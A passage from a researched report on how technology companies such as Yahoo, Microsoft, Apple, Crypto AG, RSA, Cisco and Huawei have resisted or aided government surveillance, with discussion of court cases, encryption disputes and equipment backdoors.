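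The two versions agree that Yahoo scanned everyone's mail but differ over how much it had to build, and the official had an obvious interest in making the work sound routine. The court order is an important difference from 2007. Two officials issued the earlier directives, and Yahoo complained that no judge had approved the individual surveillance, whereas a judge had approved the 2015 search. Reuters' *Yahoo, ACLU Press U.S. to Disclose Secret Surveillance Orders* (2016) reported that the order fell under the original part of FISA, which has no petition procedure for companies, so it would also have been less clear how Yahoo could object.

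Yahoo would still have had arguments against the order. A normal order names an account, but this one required the company to search hundreds of millions of people's mail to find a few messages. Albert Gidari, who had represented phone and internet companies on surveillance for twenty years, told Reuters that he had never seen such a real-time search. Other specialists thought Yahoo would have lost, because courts had already allowed the NSA to search traffic on the carriers' cables by its content. Robert Litt, the top lawyer for the US intelligence agencies, argued in Fortune (2016) that a computer scan like a virus check should not count as a search that needs a warrant. On that view, the scan does not harm people whose mail does not match. Whether such an order violates the Fourth Amendment remains unsettled, because no company has forced a public ruling on one.

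Yahoo first responded that it was "a law abiding company". The next day it called the report misleading and said the scanning "does not exist on our systems". This denial, like AT&T's in 2015, was in the present tense, and the scanning had ended more than a year before. Two weeks later Bell asked the Director of National Intelligence to confirm whether the order existed and to declassify it. Officials considered that unlikely, and according to Courthouse News, a *New York Times* reporter who requested the court papers had to sue for them.

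Other firms quickly distanced themselves. International Business Times' *Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Apple say they have not scanned emails* reported that Google said it had never received such a request and would answer "no way", and that Apple promised to oppose one in court. Facebook also said it would fight. Fortune noted that Microsoft denied ever scanning mail this way but did not say whether the government had asked. The companies risked nothing by making these promises in October 2016, when customers were angry and no order was pending. Yahoo's court record would have let it make the same promise in 2014.

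The New York Times called that record inconsistent, and also pointed to China. Yahoo had handed over journalists' emails that helped the Chinese government prosecute them, and it settled a lawsuit over this in November 2007, the month it refused the directives. Two days before the directives arrived, a congressional committee had publicly berated its chief executive, Jerry Yang, about China. Yahoo may have refused partly to restore its reputation, as Google may have when it resisted its subpoena in 2006, but this explanation is weaker for Yahoo because its refusal was secret and could not win it public credit.

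By 2015 Yahoo had a different chief executive, Mayer, and a different general counsel, Bell. Bell knew how the first case had ended, and Mayer knew about the case too, having said publicly in 2013 that she was proud of it. Staff who objected in 2015 thought Yahoo could have won. The change of leaders, the earlier defeat and the judge's approval could each help explain why Yahoo complied, but the evidence does not show how much each mattered. None of them explains why Mayer and Bell chose not to tell the security team, which was probably the most damaging thing they did.

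### Outlook, Skype and Microsoft's reply

*How Microsoft Handed the NSA Access to Encrypted Messages* (Greenwald, MacAskill and colleagues, July 2013) described how Microsoft had helped with collection under PRISM, based on internal NSA newsletters that Snowden had leaked. When Microsoft began testing its new Outlook.com service in July 2012, the NSA worried that it would be unable to read encrypted web chats. Microsoft and the FBI developed a solution, which went live on December 12, two months before the full launch. The NSA could already obtain Outlook email before it was encrypted.

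According to the newsletters, months of work between Microsoft and the FBI also meant that analysts no longer had to make a special request for files stored on SkyDrive, the company's file storage service. The NSA reported that a new capability had tripled the number of video calls it collected from Skype, the internet calling service, from July 2012. Microsoft denied having changed Skype for this purpose, and the *Guardian* amended its article to include the denial.

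Skype began cooperating before Microsoft bought it. Work to connect the service to PRISM started in November 2010, the Attorney General's directive arrived on February 4, 2011, and collection began two days later. Skype's preparation in the roughly three months before the directive was a small example of voluntary assistance, although the company probably knew the directive was coming.

Microsoft's *Responding to government legal demands for customer data*, published five days after the story, denied that any government had direct access to its customers' messages or held its encryption keys. Outlook messages were encrypted in transit, but Microsoft stored them unencrypted on its servers. When it received a valid order for a particular account, it copied that account's messages and handed them over. The company acknowledged discussing legal compliance with officials and said it had changed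 its SkyDrive process to handle a growing number of demands.

This reply contradicts the tone of the newsletters more than their facts. Microsoft had designed the service so that it could always read the messages, so it did not need to break its encryption. The government's directives to Yahoo also required more than data. They called for "all information, facilities, and assistance necessary" for the surveillance, and Section 702 uses the same language. The law therefore compelled much of the engineering, and the evidence does not show that Microsoft went beyond what was required. But the company could have designed the chats with end-to-end encryption, and Microsoft (2013) conceded that the law might sometimes require it to "maintain the ability to provide information" when it updated a product.

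Microsoft still designs some products so that it holds the keys to customers' encrypted data. Windows often backs up recovery keys to Microsoft's servers by default. In January 2026 *Forbes* reported that Microsoft, under a warrant, had given the FBI the keys to three encrypted laptops in a fraud investigation on Guam. A court can order a company to hand over a key it holds, and litigation seldom helps once a judge has signed a valid warrant.

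### What Microsoft won and lost in court

Microsoft's first lawsuit was about what it could disclose. On June 19, 2013, less than two weeks after the press revealed PRISM, it asked the secret court for permission to publish the number of national security orders it received. Google had filed a similar request the day before. Brad Smith, then Microsoft's general counsel, complained in *Standing Together for Greater Transparency* that by late August the two companies had agreed six times to give the government more time to reply.

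The companies settled in January 2014 for the reporting bands that Congress later wrote into law. Microsoft could then report that in the first half of 2013 it had received fewer than 1,000 FISA orders for content, affecting between 15,000 and 15,999 accounts. These figures supported Microsoft's claim that it did not hand over data in bulk, but the company had wanted to publish more detail.

Microsoft had a clearer success against a national security letter in 2013. The FBI had demanded information about a business customer's account and forbidden Microsoft to tell the customer. Microsoft challenged the secrecy in court, and the FBI withdrew the letter. The court papers became public in May 2014. The win set no precedent, but it protected the customers who paid Microsoft the most and could most easily leave.

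The best-known case began in December 2013, when a federal magistrate in New York issued a warrant for a customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It relied on the presumption that American laws apply only at home unless Congress says otherwise. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States, so the warrant required no action abroad.

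A district judge ruled for the government on July 31, 2014, and Microsoft agreed to be held in contempt so that it could appeal. In July 2016 an appeals court ruled for Microsoft, holding that the law in question, the Stored Communications Act, was mainly about protecting users' privacy, and that the invasion of privacy would take place where the emails were stored. The full court split four to four on whether to rehear the case, which left the ruling in place. The Supreme Court then agreed to review it.

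Microsoft was unusually well placed to bring this case. *Cooperation or Resistance?* explains that the company usually stored customers' data near where they lived and could easily tell which country a message was in. Google and Facebook moved data around a worldwide network, so a rule based on location was much harder for them to follow. Microsoft was defending a legal principle, but the rule it wanted also suited its own data centres.

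In March 2018, a month after the Supreme Court heard the case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to hand over data they control wherever they store it. The government obtained a new warrant under the act, and in April the Court declared the case moot and vacated the appeals court's ruling in Microsoft's favor.

Microsoft had lost its main argument, yet it supported the new law, as did Apple, Google, Facebook and Oath, the Verizon subsidiary that by then owned Yahoo. The act lets the United States make agreements with certain foreign governments so that providers can answer those governments' orders directly, without breaking one country's law to obey another's. Where such an agreement exists, a provider can also ask a court to cancel a warrant if complying would break the other country's law and the customer is neither an American nor living in the United States.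 The companies gained clear rules but gave up the idea that storing data abroad keeps it from American investigators.

In April 2016 Microsoft sued over secrecy orders that stopped it from telling customers when the government demanded their data. It had received 5,624 federal demands for customer data in the previous 18 months. Of these, 2,576 came with secrecy orders, and 1,752 of those orders had no end date. Microsoft argued that the orders violated its own right to free speech and its customers' Fourth Amendment right to know that the government had searched their data. In February 2017 Judge James Robart let the free-speech claim proceed but dismissed the Fourth Amendment claim because Microsoft could not sue over its customers' rights. Yahoo had been allowed to raise its customers' Fourth Amendment rights in 2008 because of the wording of the Protect America Act, so a company's ability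 to defend its customers in court can depend on which law the government uses.

In October 2017 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to justify each secrecy order individually and normally to limit it to a year, and Microsoft dropped the suit before it reached a final judgment. In 2021 a Microsoft executive, Tom Burt, told Congress that the company was still receiving between 2,400 and 3,500 federal secrecy orders a year, a faster rate than the one it had sued over.

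Microsoft kept answering thousands of ordinary demands throughout these years. It challenged certain terms, such as secrecy and the location of data, mostly in public. Yahoo had challenged the surveillance itself, in secret and under threat of a large fine.

### The fear of lost sales

Smith was open about one motive when Microsoft announced stronger encryption in December 2013, writing that "many of our customers have serious concerns about government surveillance of the Internet." A foreign government or bank that stores its files with an American company has to consider whether American agencies can read them, and it can buy from someone else. A lawsuit was a way to show these customers that the company would defend them.

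In an early forecast of the damage, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated in August 2013 that American cloud companies could lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion in sales over three years. The foundation relied partly on a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 10 percent of respondents outside the United States had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56 percent said they were less likely to use one. It assumed that American firms would lose 10 percent of the foreign market in the low case and 20 percent in the high one. James Staten, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, suggested the wider loss could reach $180 billion.

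Some customers left. *The New York Times* reported in March 2014 that Microsoft had lost business from Brazil's government, and Germany's government announced that June that it would end a contract with Verizon. But the industry grew very quickly overall. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $4.6 billion in 2014 to $12.2 billion in 2016. Microsoft's sales of cloud services to businesses were running at $4.4 billion a year in mid-2014 and more than $12 billion two years later.

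Forrester concluded in 2015 that the losses would be far smaller than it had feared, while the think tank insisted that they would exceed its high estimate. The companies might have grown even faster without Snowden's disclosures, so the sales figures don't prove they lost nothing. The larger forecasts still look badly wrong. Forecasters assumed that what customers said in the first weeks of the scandal would predict what they bought for years, and few foreign competitors could match the American services.

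Executives in 2013, however, had to act on the forecasts without knowing they would prove wrong. Eichensehr (2019) observed in *Digital Switzerlands* that American technology firms had moved from colluding with governments to opposing them at least some of the time, and "could easily switch back". Microsoft's commercial reason to resist has outlasted the scandal. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened. European governments have since become more interested in buying from European suppliers.

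### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's most recent dispute involved an intelligence agency that was its customer. On August 6, 2025, the *Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew outlet *Local Call*, reported that Microsoft's cloud held recordings of Palestinians' phone calls stored by Unit 8200, Israel's military signals intelligence agency and rough equivalent of the NSA. The unit had kept millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank on servers in the Netherlands since 2022, and its officers told the reporters they had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had met the unit's commander in 2021, but the company said he had not known what the unit planned to store.

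In May, Microsoft had announced that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Microsoft employees, like Google's, had been protesting against their company's military contracts for more than a year, and in August some of them occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired several protesters.

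On September 25 Smith told staff that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. The company had disabled some storage and AI subscriptions for one unit of the ministry. "We do not provide technology to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians," he wrote. The reviewers had used Microsoft's own business records and not looked at the ministry's files, because the company promises its customers privacy.

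The decision left in place Microsoft's other work for the Israeli military and its cybersecurity services to Israel. It also did little to stop the surveillance, at least at first. The *Guardian*'s sources said that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out within days of the August report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft's role, including in that transfer. Microsoft said that its customer owned the data and had chosen to move it.

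No law compelled Microsoft to serve Unit 8200, and Microsoft's terms of service already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. The company enforced those terms only after journalists reported what the unit was doing. Microsoft had promised customers privacy to reassure them after 2013, and that promise also made it harder for the company to see how an intelligence agency was using its services.

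## Apple: encryption disputes in the United States, Britain and China

Microsoft could give the FBI the keys to encrypted laptops because it had stored copies of those keys. Apple designed the iPhone so that the company would have no key to give, and it has fought the American and British governments over encryption. In China, however, it moved its customers' cloud data and the encryption keys into a data centre run by a state-owned company. The three cases help separate what Apple wants from what each country's law lets it do.

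### How Apple stopped being able to unlock iPhones

Until 2014, police with a warrant could send Apple a locked iPhone and get back photos, messages and other data. Federal prosecutors later said the company had helped in this way at least 70 times since 2008.

In September 2014 Apple released iOS 8, a new version of the iPhone's operating system. It encrypted most of the data on the phone with a key derived from the owner's passcode and a secret number built into the processor. Apple keeps no record of either. Nobody can read the secret number out of the chip, so anyone guessing the passcode has to do it on the phone itself. Apple announced that it could no longer carry out warrants for data on these phones. Rozenshtein calls this kind of engineering "technological unilateralism."

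The change did not cover iCloud, Apple's online storage service. Apple still held the encryption keys to most of what customers stored there, including phone backups, so investigators could often use iCloud to get data they could no longer extract from a phone.

### The San Bernardino order

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The next day the FBI seized Farook's work phone, an iPhone 5c that belonged to his employer, the county.

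Apple helped the investigation at first. Its chief executive, Tim Cook, wrote in *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) that the company had complied with subpoenas and search warrants in the case and had its engineers advise the FBI. Apple handed over Farook's iCloud backups, the last from October 19, six weeks before the attack. The phone might have made a newer backup over a familiar wireless network, but the county had ruled that out by resetting the iCloud password at the FBI's request.

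The phone itself was protected by a numeric passcode. It could erase its data after ten wrong guesses, and it imposed longer and longer delays between them. On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, who had heard only from the government, ordered Apple to write software that would do three things:

- turn off the automatic erasure;
- let the FBI enter guesses electronically instead of by hand;
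- remove the added delays between guesses.

The phone's hardware took about 80 milliseconds to test each passcode. Without the other protections, a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in under 14 minutes and all one million six-digit ones in about 22 hours. The FBI needed Apple's help because an iPhone will install a new operating system only if Apple has digitally signed it.

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used the act to make a telephone company help install a device that recorded the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden was, and whether the government needed the help. Prosecutors argued that Apple met each test. They said it had made the phone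 and controlled what software would run on it, the work was modest for a company of its size, and nobody else could do it. They also had a warrant and the consent of the phone's owner, and the order let Apple keep the software on its premises and restrict it to that one phone.

Apple replied that the telephone company had used equipment it already had, whereas the FBI wanted a product that did not exist. Apple estimated that six to ten staff would need two to four weeks to build the product. It also argued that Congress had considered giving the government this power but had not, and that making its programmers write and sign code against their beliefs would violate the First Amendment. Cook compared the software to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks.

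The master-key comparison was Apple's weakest argument. Software tied to one phone's identifier would not run on another unless Apple signed it again, so a thief could not simply have reused it. But courts could have repeatedly ordered Apple to sign it for other phones. The Manhattan district attorney said he had 175 locked iPhones he wanted opened, and the FBI's director, James Comey, conceded to Congress that other courts would look to the ruling. On February 29 a magistrate judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar request in a drug case, finding that the All Writs Act did not authorize the order.

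Pym never ruled on Apple's objections. On March 21, the day before the hearing, prosecutors told her that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later they reported that the method had worked and withdrew the request. The phone contained only information about Farook's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter's iPhone was delayed* (2018).

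The government had told the court that it needed Apple's help. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, concluded that this was true when officials said it, but that the FBI had not searched thoroughly for alternatives. The FBI unit handling the phone mostly dealt with criminal cases. The head of a second unit, which had classified hacking tools, said no one asked him for help before a managers' meeting on February 11, five days before the order. He then contacted his suppliers, including one he knew was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution. That supplier demonstrated its solution to the FBI's leaders on March 20.

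The same official said the head of the first unit "was definitely not happy" that the case against Apple could not continue. Amy Hess, then a senior FBI official, told the inspectors that the bureau had seen the phone as "the poster child case" for its wider campaign on encryption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) took the findings as support for its suspicion that the FBI wanted a precedent more than the phone. The suspicion seems right about some officials, but the second unit's chief pressed his supplier to finish even though success would end the lawsuit.

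### Britain's secret notice

British law gives the government a power that the FBI had sought under the All Writs Act of 1789. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications company a technical capability notice, which requires it to build and maintain the means to carry out future warrants. The notice can require a company to remove encryption it has applied, and it can cover actions outside Britain. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, weigh its cost and technical feasibility, and get the approval of a Judicial Commissioner, one of the senior judges who oversee surveillance. Investigators still need a warrant each time they use the capability.

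The company must comply and needs permission to reveal that the notice exists. It can ask the Home Secretary to review the notice, and can then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears surveillance complaints partly in secret.

Apple received a notice in January 2025 concerning Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting it had introduced in December 2022. With the setting on, the keys to ten more types of iCloud data, including backups, photos and notes, exist only on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the data. The notice required Apple to be able to provide that data, for users anywhere in the world, under a warrant, according to court papers described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

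*The Washington Post* revealed the demand on February 7. From February 21, British customers could no longer turn the setting on. Apple told them that it was "deeply disappointed" but gave no reason, because the law forbade it to mention a notice. Apple could not turn the setting off remotely for existing users, and said it would give them a period to do so themselves. Messages and video calls kept their end-to-end encryption, as did 15 types of cloud data that have it by default.

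Apple presented the withdrawal as a refusal to build a backdoor. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, observed that it also looks like compliance, because Apple holds the keys to the data of customers without the setting and can hand over that data under a warrant. Both descriptions are partly right, since the withdrawal gave the government much of what it wanted from new British users but nothing from users elsewhere.

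Apple also challenged the notice before the tribunal. The Home Office wanted even the existence of the case kept secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal allowed the parties' names and the subject of the claim to become public (Singh and Johnson, 2025, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department*).

The American government put more pressure on Britain than Apple could. President Trump compared the demand to "something that you hear about with China", and Tulsi Gabbard, then his Director of National Intelligence, ordered a legal review. Martin (2026) noted in *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access* that a worldwide notice appeared to conflict with the CLOUD Act agreement between the two countries, which bars each from targeting the other's citizens. On August 19, 2025, Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans'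 data.

The Home Office issued a new order in September, reportedly limited to British users. British officials told the *Financial Times* that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw the order. In October the tribunal dismissed Apple's case because of a "change in circumstances". American diplomacy had protected American users, but British customers still could not turn the setting on.

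Bernard Keenan, a law lecturer at University College London, suggested to Computer Weekly that Apple may have thought it would lose against the narrower order. But Apple filed a second claim in July 2026 and confirmed it publicly on August 3, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Apple launches legal appeal over UK demand for user data* (2026). Two American legislators told the tribunal that Britain had allowed Apple to brief the US Attorney General and Vice President about the matter, but not Congress.

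On November 19, 2026, the tribunal confirmed that Apple had received a notice. The Home Secretary had argued that confirming the notice would damage national security, and her witness maintained that ministers and officials had "consistently neither confirmed nor denied" it. But newspapers had been citing government sources for months, and the Home Secretary produced no assessment of any harm from the disclosures in April 2025, according to the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026). The judges thought that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. No British court had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes, according to Keenan and Basri's *The Ticker Tape* (2026).

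The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. In their judgment, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) expected a full hearing in the first half of 2027. The hearing will also cover a claim by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty, and parts of it will be held in secret. The government now says the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep the ability to help that it already had.

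### iCloud in China

China's Cybersecurity Law took effect in June 2017 and required many companies to store Chinese users' data inside the country. Other rules prevent foreign firms from running cloud services there without a licensed local partner. On February 28, 2018, Apple transferred the iCloud accounts of customers in mainland China to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the government of Guizhou province. Apple said it had argued unsuccessfully against applying these laws to iCloud.

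Apple also moved the encryption keys. It had previously kept them in the United States, so Chinese authorities who wanted the contents of an account had to go through the American legal system. After the move they could use Chinese law, which lets the police approve their own demands without going to an independent court. Apple said that it, not its partner, would control the keys and that it had built no backdoor, but its new terms of service gave both companies access to everything customers stored.

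In May 2021 *The New York Times* reported, based on internal Apple documents and interviews with current and former employees, that Apple had planned to protect the keys with the specialised devices it used in other countries. China would not approve them, so Apple designed its own devices and kept them in the Chinese data centres, where state employees physically managed the computers. Apple had also made Guizhou-Cloud the legal owner of the data. American law restricts Apple from giving customers' messages to foreign police, but this arrangement let Chinese authorities send their demands to Guizhou-Cloud instead.

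The reporters found no proof that the Chinese government had read the data. Apple replied that it had never compromised its users' security in China and that it still controlled the keys. That may be true, but independent security experts told the newspaper that Apple would struggle to keep out a government with physical control of the machines.

### Principle or product

Those who think Apple acts on principle can point to San Bernardino, where it refused to unlock the phone even though 51 percent of Americans in a February 2016 Pew survey thought it should and only 38 percent thought it should not. A company concerned only with its image could have complied under protest or picked a more sympathetic case. They can also point to Britain, where Apple sued a second time after the notice had reportedly been narrowed and the American government had lost interest. Apple also openly gave up a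 feature there rather than keep offering it with a hidden weakness.

The best evidence for a more commercial interpretation of Apple's decisions comes from China. Greater China, which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan, brought in about $52 billion of Apple's $266 billion in sales in 2018, and Chinese factories assembled most of its products. Withdrawing iCloud there would have put far more of Apple's business at risk than withdrawing an optional setting in Britain. Apple's defenders can answer that Chinese customers would then have used local services with even less protection. That argument is reasonable, but a company could use it to justify almost any concession.

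*The New York Times* calculated from Apple's transparency reports that in the three years before China's Cybersecurity Law took effect, the company gave Chinese authorities the contents of no iCloud accounts and challenged 42 requests. In the next three years, it provided contents in nine cases and challenged three requests. This change seems to be due more to the law than to any shift in Apple's values.

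The same reports show that Apple gave American authorities the contents of iCloud accounts in 10,781 cases between 2013 and June 2020. American courts have direct power over Apple, and American police use it constantly, while the Chinese total may leave out anything the Chinese authorities obtained through Guizhou-Cloud. The totals therefore don't show that Chinese customers were safer.

Requests to remove apps give a clearer comparison, because Apple runs the App Store everywhere. In the two years to June 2020, Apple agreed to 91 percent of China's requests and removed 1,217 apps, compared with 40 percent of requests and 253 apps for all other countries combined.

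Apple has also been cautious about cloud encryption in the United States. In January 2020 Reuters reported that Apple had dropped a plan for end-to-end encryption of iCloud backups about two years earlier, after the FBI objected. Reuters's sources disagreed about whether the objection was the reason, and some thought Apple feared that customers would lock themselves out of their data. No law required Apple to consult the FBI or take its advice. In 2021 Apple announced that it would scan photos on customers' phones for images of child abuse before the photos were uploaded to iCloud. It shelved the plan in 2022 after critics warned that governments could demand searches for other material.

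Apple finally offered encrypted backups in December 2022, despite renewed objections from the FBI, but customers had to turn them on themselves. Its notice to British users described the setting as available "everywhere else in the world", which would include China. A Chinese customer who uses it should be able to remove most of their keys from the Guizhou data centre. Beijing has not publicly demanded that Apple withdraw the setting.

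Apple's firmest commitment therefore seems to be a narrow one, not to write software for breaking into phones it has already sold. It has held to that in court and in public. With cloud data, it has usually kept the encryption keys by default and accepted local law when refusing would have meant losing a major market.

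## Crypto AG, RSA Security, Cisco and Huawei: the question of hidden access in equipment

Apple refused to write software that would let the FBI into a phone it had already sold. Other suppliers have shipped equipment or software that gave an intelligence agency access, sometimes without knowing it. The CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, whereas Cisco says it knew nothing about what the NSA did to its routers.

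### Crypto AG and its secret owners

Crypto AG sold encryption machines to some 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm*. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had agreed in the 1950s not to sell his best models to countries that worried American intelligence. In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the company. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s to the CIA, which kept the company until 2018. *The Washington Post*, a German broadcaster and a Swiss one revealed the ownership in February 2020, using an internal CIA history.

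A typical machine turned a secret key into a long stream of characters that looked random, and combined the stream with the message. The recipient's machine, set to the same key, produced the same stream and removed it. The message was safe only if nobody else could predict the stream. NSA specialists helped design the machines so that the stream contained patterns their computers could find. The machines still worked normally, so customers had no reason to suspect them. The company sold secure versions to friendly governments.

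Only a few executives at Crypto AG knew who owned the company, so most of the staff never had a chance to agree or refuse to help intelligence agencies. In 1977 the company fired an engineer, Peter Frutiger, after he fixed weaknesses in Syria's machines and the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months over a weakness he knew nothing about.

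A Swiss parliamentary committee investigated for nine months and reported in November 2020. Its main finding, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*, was that the Swiss intelligence service had known about the CIA's role since 1993 and later worked with the Americans to gather information abroad. The service did not tell the government, which learned of the arrangement only in late 2019. The Local (2020) reported that the committee still held the government partly responsible for years of exports of "vulnerable" machines. The committee also concluded that the operation had been legal. Few countries that had bought the machines protested, and Swissinfo suggested that any comment would have meant admitting their own negligence.

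### RSA Security and the NSA's random numbers

RSA Security, an American company, sold BSAFE, a toolkit that other firms used to add encryption to their products. In the 1990s RSA led the industry's campaign against the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip for which the government would have held spare keys. About a decade later it chose Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted, as BSAFE's default random-number generator.

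Encryption software needs random numbers to make its keys. The generator that produces them keeps a secret number, called its state, which it uses to calculate each output and then the next state. Dual_EC_DRBG did this with P and Q, two fixed points on an elliptic curve that were listed in the published standard. It multiplied Q by the state to get its output and P by the state to get its next state, keeping only one coordinate of each result. Working backwards from the output to the state is impossible in practice, so the output should reveal nothing about the state.

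But whoever chose the points could have picked a secret number *d* and set P equal to *d* times Q. Nobody else can work out *d* from P and Q. An eavesdropper who knew *d* could multiply the output, *s*Q, by *d* to get *s*P, which gives the generator's next state and therefore every number it will produce afterwards, including encryption keys. The generator left 16 bits off each output, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities.

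Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in August 2007. The NSA had supplied the points and never explained how it chose them. Nobody has published *d*, but Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy judged in 2013 that it was "fairly certain" the backdoor existed.

That December, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made the generator the default in BSAFE. The division that sold BSAFE had taken in only $27.5 million the year before, according to *NSA Paid RSA $10 Million to Use Flawed Security Standard* (Tom's Guide). RSA adopted the generator before NIST, the US standards agency, had approved it, and the NSA then cited that early use to argue for approval.

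In a statement quoted by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier in *NSA Spying*, RSA "categorically" denied having a secret contract to use a "known flawed" generator. It said it chose the generator in 2004, when the NSA "had a trusted role" in efforts to strengthen encryption. The denial covered what RSA knew and intended, but did not dispute the payment.

RSA may well not have known about the backdoor in 2004, and several current and former employees told Reuters that officials had misled the company. Its conduct after 2007 is harder to defend. Researchers had by then publicly explained how the backdoor could work, yet RSA kept the generator as its default until NIST advised against using it in September 2013. NIST removed the generator from its recommendations in April 2014.

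A backdoor of this kind can also help someone other than the agency that designed it. In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks disclosed that intruders had altered its software. Researchers found that Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own choice of the point Q, and that the intruders had replaced it with theirs.

### Cisco's intercepted shipments

The NSA got into some equipment without asking the maker. Its 2010 internal newsletter *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINTs Hardest Targets* described how staff diverted shipments of network devices to customers. They opened the boxes carefully, installed beacons, repacked the devices and sent them on. The newsletter ranked these interceptions among the "most productive operations" of the agency's hacking unit. In one case, a beacon made contact after several months and gave the NSA access to the customer's network.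 *Der Spiegel* published a fuller version of the newsletter in January 2015, which identified the customer as Syria's state telephone company.

The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the newsletter in a book in May 2014, with a photograph of staff opening a box marked with Cisco's logo. Cisco told TechRadar that any tampering had happened "without Cisco's knowledge or permission" (*If the US government tapped Cisco routers*). eWeek reported that Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to President Obama that month, "We simply cannot operate this way." According to SecurityWeek's *Cisco's John Chambers Complains to Obama Over NSA's Spying Practices*, he also complained that the practice was hurting American technology companies' business abroad.

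Cisco's denial is plausible. The newsletter credited other intelligence agencies with helping but did not mention the manufacturer, and an agency would have had less need to open shipments in transit if the supplier had been willing to help.

Cisco had received no order, so it could not challenge the interceptions as Yahoo had challenged its directives. Instead, it shipped equipment for its most sensitive customers to addresses with no connection to the buyer, so that an agency would not know which boxes to intercept (Schneier, 2015, *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*). Cisco's security chief admitted that this could not guarantee safety.

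### Huawei and China's 2017 intelligence law

Huawei, a Chinese company, is one of the world's largest makers of network equipment. American officials have long warned that China could use its products for spying, and they gained a legal argument when China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request this help. The law does not provide an independent court where companies can contest a request, as Yahoo did in the United States in 2007.

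Huawei answered with an opinion from a Chinese law firm, Zhong Lun. The firm argued that no Chinese law allows the agencies to order an equipment maker to install backdoors, and that Article 7 does not apply to Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. It also cited Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect the lawful rights of individuals and organisations. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that he would refuse any request to spy on customers.

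Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the wording matters much less than whether a company could resist the Communist Party in practice. Clarke has the stronger argument. Apple, a foreign company, could not get an exemption for iCloud despite its enormous economic weight in China, and Huawei is far less able to refuse because its leaders and headquarters are there.

That makes it likely that Huawei would comply, but does not show that it has. Britain had a special centre examine Huawei's products and source code for years. In March 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects in the company's software engineering, but Britain's cybersecurity agency did not think Chinese state interference had caused them. In 2020 American officials told reporters that Huawei could secretly use the access points that carriers maintain for police wiretaps. Huawei denied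 it, and the officials published no evidence. No government has publicly proved that Huawei built a backdoor for Beijing. Snowden's documents showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, partly to look for links to the Chinese military and partly to learn how to exploit equipment that Huawei sold to other countries.

Governments can still have good reasons to avoid Huawei without such proof. A network stays in service for many years, and its supplier keeps sending software updates, so a harmless product could become harmful later. In July 2020 Britain told its carriers to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027.

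The same law applies to Chinese AI developers such as DeepSeek, whose app stores users' conversations in China. Customers who run DeepSeek's downloadable models on their own computers do not have to send the company their conversations.

### Why access through equipment stays hidden

Transparency reports count legal demands, so they would have missed all these arrangements. Crypto AG's owners did not need to send the company a demand, RSA had a commercial contract, and the NSA did not ask Cisco for anything. Once altered equipment is in use, an agency can collect messages from it without making further requests that a company might count.

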